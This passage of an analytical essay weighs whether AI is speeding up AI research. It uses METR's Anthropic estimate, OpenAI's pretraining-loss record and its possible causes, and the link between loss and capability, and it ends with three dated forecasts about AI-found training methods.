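These forecasts don't imply that people will be unable to read the new designs, since an automated researcher could invent a hundred optimizers as short as Lion. Forecasts of opaque designs are rarer, and the best-known ones have no dates. Clune expected in 2019 that a successful AI-generating algorithm would produce a machine whose workings we don't understand, but he mainly meant the finished intelligence. Byrnes expected people to keep writing the learning algorithm, partly because an opaque one would run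 too slowly.

Chan and colleagues consider a loss of understanding possible but don't give it a probability or a date. Automated research might use mathematics that is new to people, or contain errors that people find hard to notice. Researchers who no longer work on the code themselves might also lose the detailed knowledge they need to spot mistakes. But Chan and colleagues also see reasons for hope, because AI systems leave extensive logs, which can make their work easier to audit than a person's, and people freed from writing routine code could spend more time checking.

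Even simple designs could become hard to keep up with if they arrive quickly enough. Suppose a team can properly study two changes to its training code each day, but agents propose twenty good ones. The team must either delay most of them or adopt them unexamined. Each change might be only ten readable lines, but if the team adopts them unexamined, after a few months nobody would understand the training code as a whole. How much AI has already accelerated research therefore matters.

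### The speed-up at Anthropic

METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Their main measure of progress was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Since October 2025 Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration, but called that judgment substantially uncertain.

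Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked out how much faster researchers must have become for progress to double. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but had no part in the Anthropic study. Her starting point is

effective compute = training compute × savings from better methods

Suppose that in a normal year training compute and the efficiency of methods each triple, so effective compute grows 9-fold. Progress at twice the speed would mean two years' growth in one year, or 81-fold. If training compute still only triples, methods must become 27 times as efficient, which is three normal years of improvement in one.

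Research needs experiments as well as researchers. Cotra assumes the two matter equally, so that

research speed ∝ √(labour × experiment compute)

With the same compute for experiments, tripling the pace takes nine times the labour. Cotra gives a range of 4 to 9 times. She thinks today's figure may be closer to 10, because researchers use up the easiest ideas first. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about 12. The estimate depends heavily on the formula. If labour had twice the weight of compute, tripling the pace would take only about five times the labour.

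Cotra writes that if the acceleration keeps compounding, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. In *Updates from METR report*, Tom Davidson (2026) now expects full automation of AI research much sooner than before, but is only moderately more confident that an intelligence explosion would follow. Compute for experiments could still become a bottleneck later, and some improvements may appear only in larger training runs.

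*nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a page its pseudonymous author still adds to, disputes METR's explanation. OpenAI's ECI scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced models trained with large-scale reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. Anthropic's scores show a similar change only in late 2025, perhaps because Anthropic was later to get the full benefit of the same human-designed technique. METR agrees that causes other than AI probably contributed at first, but it thinks AI is now the main cause. Outsiders can't check the evidence for this because Anthropic redacted it.

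Even if METR is right, the result doesn't show whether people or AI systems design the methods. Agents that write code, repair crashed runs and analyse results could make researchers ten times faster while people still supply every important idea.

### OpenAI's loss record

Pretraining loss bears more directly on the question, because better architectures and optimizers should lower it. With his November 22 post, Pachocki published the loss of 13 base models (models that have finished pretraining but not the later training stages). OpenAI tested them all on the same held-out sample of its own code.

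GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. At a loss of 0.91, a model typically assigns the correct next token a probability of 40 per cent, compared with 47 per cent at 0.76. This small difference matters because it applies to every token in a long program or proof.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the record of pretraining loss. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year up to February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. They left out an unreleased internal model. With so few models, one or two can move either line substantially. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR later gave a range of four to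 ten times, depending on the fitting method.

The ratio is also high because the earlier decline was slow. If the loss had been falling by 0.035 a year before the break, the same fall afterwards would be an acceleration of only 4.5 times. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, nearly three years apart, had almost the same loss. OpenAI's models improved greatly in that time, but mostly through training after pretraining.

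### A catch-up or a new pace?

The simplest explanation is that OpenAI caught up after neglecting pretraining. gw (2026) criticizes METR in *gw's Shortform* for not treating this as the default hypothesis. By gw's account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, then described a model from about March 2026, code-named Spud, as two years of research producing results all at once. OpenAI could have combined those improvements with computing power it hadn't yet used for pretraining. Outsiders estimate that the largest training runs take three to four months, which would leave time for another one between Spud and GPT-6.2.

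The numbers fit the catch-up explanation fairly well. The fall from 0.91 in early 2023 to 0.76 in 2026 averages between 0.04 and 0.05 a year. OpenAI might have seen roughly that rate throughout if it had trained a larger model with its latest methods every year. Standard scaling laws would predict a gradual slowdown, so catch-up may not explain all of the sevenfold acceleration, but it makes the acceleration much less puzzling.

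AI-found methods are a poor explanation for the start of the break. A model released around March 2026 needed most of its training recipe in place by the end of 2025, and agents had begun improving rapidly on TasteVal only that December. AI could have contributed much more to later models. It could also have helped engineers implement human ideas faster, which would lower the loss without any AI-made design.

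The best check so far is Anthropic's figures, which Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer and a co-founder, published on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Techkoll reports that METR thinks Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026. The two companies used different test data, so their figures aren't directly comparable. But if AI-found methods had caused most of OpenAI's break, Anthropic would probably have had a similarly sharp one, given how much AI is speeding up its research. Anthropic's weaker change suggests that much of OpenAI's was a recovery from a slow period.

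A measurement artifact could explain some of the rest. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and may not have corrected for this. If a new tokenizer covers the same file with 10 per cent fewer tokens, each token carries more information, and an equally good model has a loss about 11 per cent higher. GPT-4's 0.91 would become 1.01. An uncorrected switch would have hidden real progress before 2026 and made the later acceleration look too large, but it wouldn't have caused the fall in 2026.

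The philosopher Toby Ord raised another possible problem, which is that recent models train on more code and OpenAI tested them on code. Vladimir Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* offers some evidence against this. He measured the losses of 19 open-weight models on code, web text and a mixture of other texts, and the three losses rose and fell together. These were other companies' models, though, and the sample OpenAI used was small. If OpenAI's own recent models wrote some of the code in that sample, similar models might also predict it unusually well.

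The evidence favours a catch-up as the largest cause, with some contribution from AI that nobody outside OpenAI can measure. The two explanations lead to different predictions for 2027. A catch-up should end once OpenAI has used its accumulated ideas and spare computing power, so the yearly fall in loss would shrink back towards 0.05. If AI-found methods are taking over, the yearly fall should stay near 0.156 or grow. At 0.156 a year, a model with a loss of 0.76 would have a successor at 0.70 in about five months. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities between 0.68 and 0.70.

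### Loss and capability

The ECI shows no break in early 2026 to match the one in OpenAI's loss, and neither does a similar index that METR maintains. METR's Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich offered a hypothesis to explain this in a December 5 note, which Techkoll summarizes. They suggested that benchmark scores depend both on how well the base model predicts text and on how well the model uses additional output, such as a long chain of reasoning. Scores can therefore rise even when the base model is no better at predicting text, and the balance between the two abilities has changed over time in OpenAI's models. METR reviews such notes less thoroughly than its reports.

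There is good evidence that capability can rise without a fall in loss. Lorica notes that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss, but o3 scored 149 on capability and GPT-4o scored 127, largely because of reinforcement learning. Ivanov found that open-weight models with the same loss gained 6.9 ECI points a year, about half the 13.3 points a year gained by the best open-weight models.

Some kinds of AI-made design can therefore have no effect on loss. If a company replaced GRPO with a learned rule like DiscoRL and its models became much better at reasoning, the base model's loss wouldn't change. A lower loss may also come entirely from more compute or better data, without any new design.

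### Inside the companies

A few more numbers would be enough to separate the effect of better methods from the effect of more compute. Raschka (2026) would like to see OpenAI's losses plotted against training compute instead of release dates, in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*. Davidson (2026) uses invented figures to describe a more precise test in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*

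Suppose a company trained last year's model with 1 unit of compute and this year's with 3, and that last year's methods would have needed 10 units to match the new model. The new methods seem to save a factor of 3.3, which includes any benefit that appears only at the larger scale. To exclude that benefit, the company trains a model with the new methods on 1 unit and estimates how much compute the old methods would need to match it. If the answer is 2.5 units, the new methods save a factor of 2.5 at last year's scale. For OpenAI, a small saving at fixed compute would point to delayed scaling, and a large saving would point to better methods. Neither result would show whether people or AI found those methods.

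Outsiders can't tell from a loss curve which architecture or optimizer produced it, who designed them, or whether the staff can explain them. METR had far better access at Anthropic, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to protect information that could help other developers move faster. Companies have the strongest reason to hide the most effective AI-found methods, so the public record probably understates how many exist.

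Chan and colleagues propose measures that companies could report without revealing their methods. These measures include how researchers divide their time, how companies split computing power between uses, how often staff rely on AI for high-stakes decisions, and what permissions AI systems have. The measure most relevant to human understanding, and one of the most laborious, is a retrospective check for defects that human reviewers missed in AI-generated work. A company could add two simple counts for each new model: how many changes to its training recipe came from AI, and how many of those its staff had tested separately.

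### Three statements to score

Open-weight models are easier to follow, because anyone who runs one needs to know its architecture. The weights don't reveal the optimizer, but developers often name it in a technical report. The odds here are rough judgments based on the cases and the evidence on pace.

*By December 31, 2027, independent researchers will have confirmed at least three AI-found pretraining methods, each of which saves 10 per cent or more of the compute for a language model with at least a billion parameters.*

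This is a modest version of Pachocki's avalanche. Each method would have to beat a well-tuned current recipe, including Muon or something better, and retuning existing settings wouldn't count. Arrangements of known layers found by search have already beaten the Llama 3.2 architecture at up to 8 billion parameters, while an agent's improved version of Muon has a result only at 124 million. Agents are getting better quickly, so the odds are about even. Public code and repeat tests like those of Wen and colleagues would settle whether the statement is true. Three confirmed methods would be strong evidence for Pachocki's view, but fewer would be weaker evidence against it, since OpenAI might have found dozens and published none.

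*By December 31, 2028, the developer of at least one of the five open-weight models with the highest ECI scores will report that it used an AI-found optimizer for most of the model's pretraining.*

The search or agent must have done most of the design work, as Byrnes's test requires. Neither Lion nor any learned optimizer has such a place yet, but developers will switch quickly for a real gain, as Moonshot AI did with Muon. Odds of about 40 per cent seem reasonable, partly because a developer might use such an optimizer without reporting its origin. The ECI rankings and the developers' technical reports would show whether the forecast came true.

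If the statement comes true, the same reports should show whether the optimizer is opaque. An optimizer whose update rule is stored in learned weights seems much less likely, at perhaps 5 per cent. That estimate would rise if a learned optimizer beat a well-tuned Muon by a margin that didn't shrink between 1 billion and 10 billion parameters.

*By December 31, 2029, a published test of an AI-made training recipe with at least ten changes will find that the savings from the separate changes, multiplied together, differ from the saving of the whole recipe by more than a factor of three.*

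This tests understanding, because people who know what each part does should be able to predict roughly what the parts do together. The human improvements that Gundlach and colleagues studied would narrowly pass, with a gap of 2.7. AI-made recipes could do worse, because agents often make several changes at once and keep whatever combination works. But an agent that tests each change separately, as Karpathy's did, might produce a recipe whose parts are easier to predict than those of human designs.

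The test needs at least twelve training runs: one with the original recipe, one with each of the ten changes alone, and one with all ten together. Each run also needs its own tuning, which is expensive, but a large laboratory could afford it for a billion-parameter model. If somebody runs the test, a gap of more than three is about as likely as not. A human recipe with the same number of changes should go through the same test, because a large gap would mean little if human designs were just as unpredictable.
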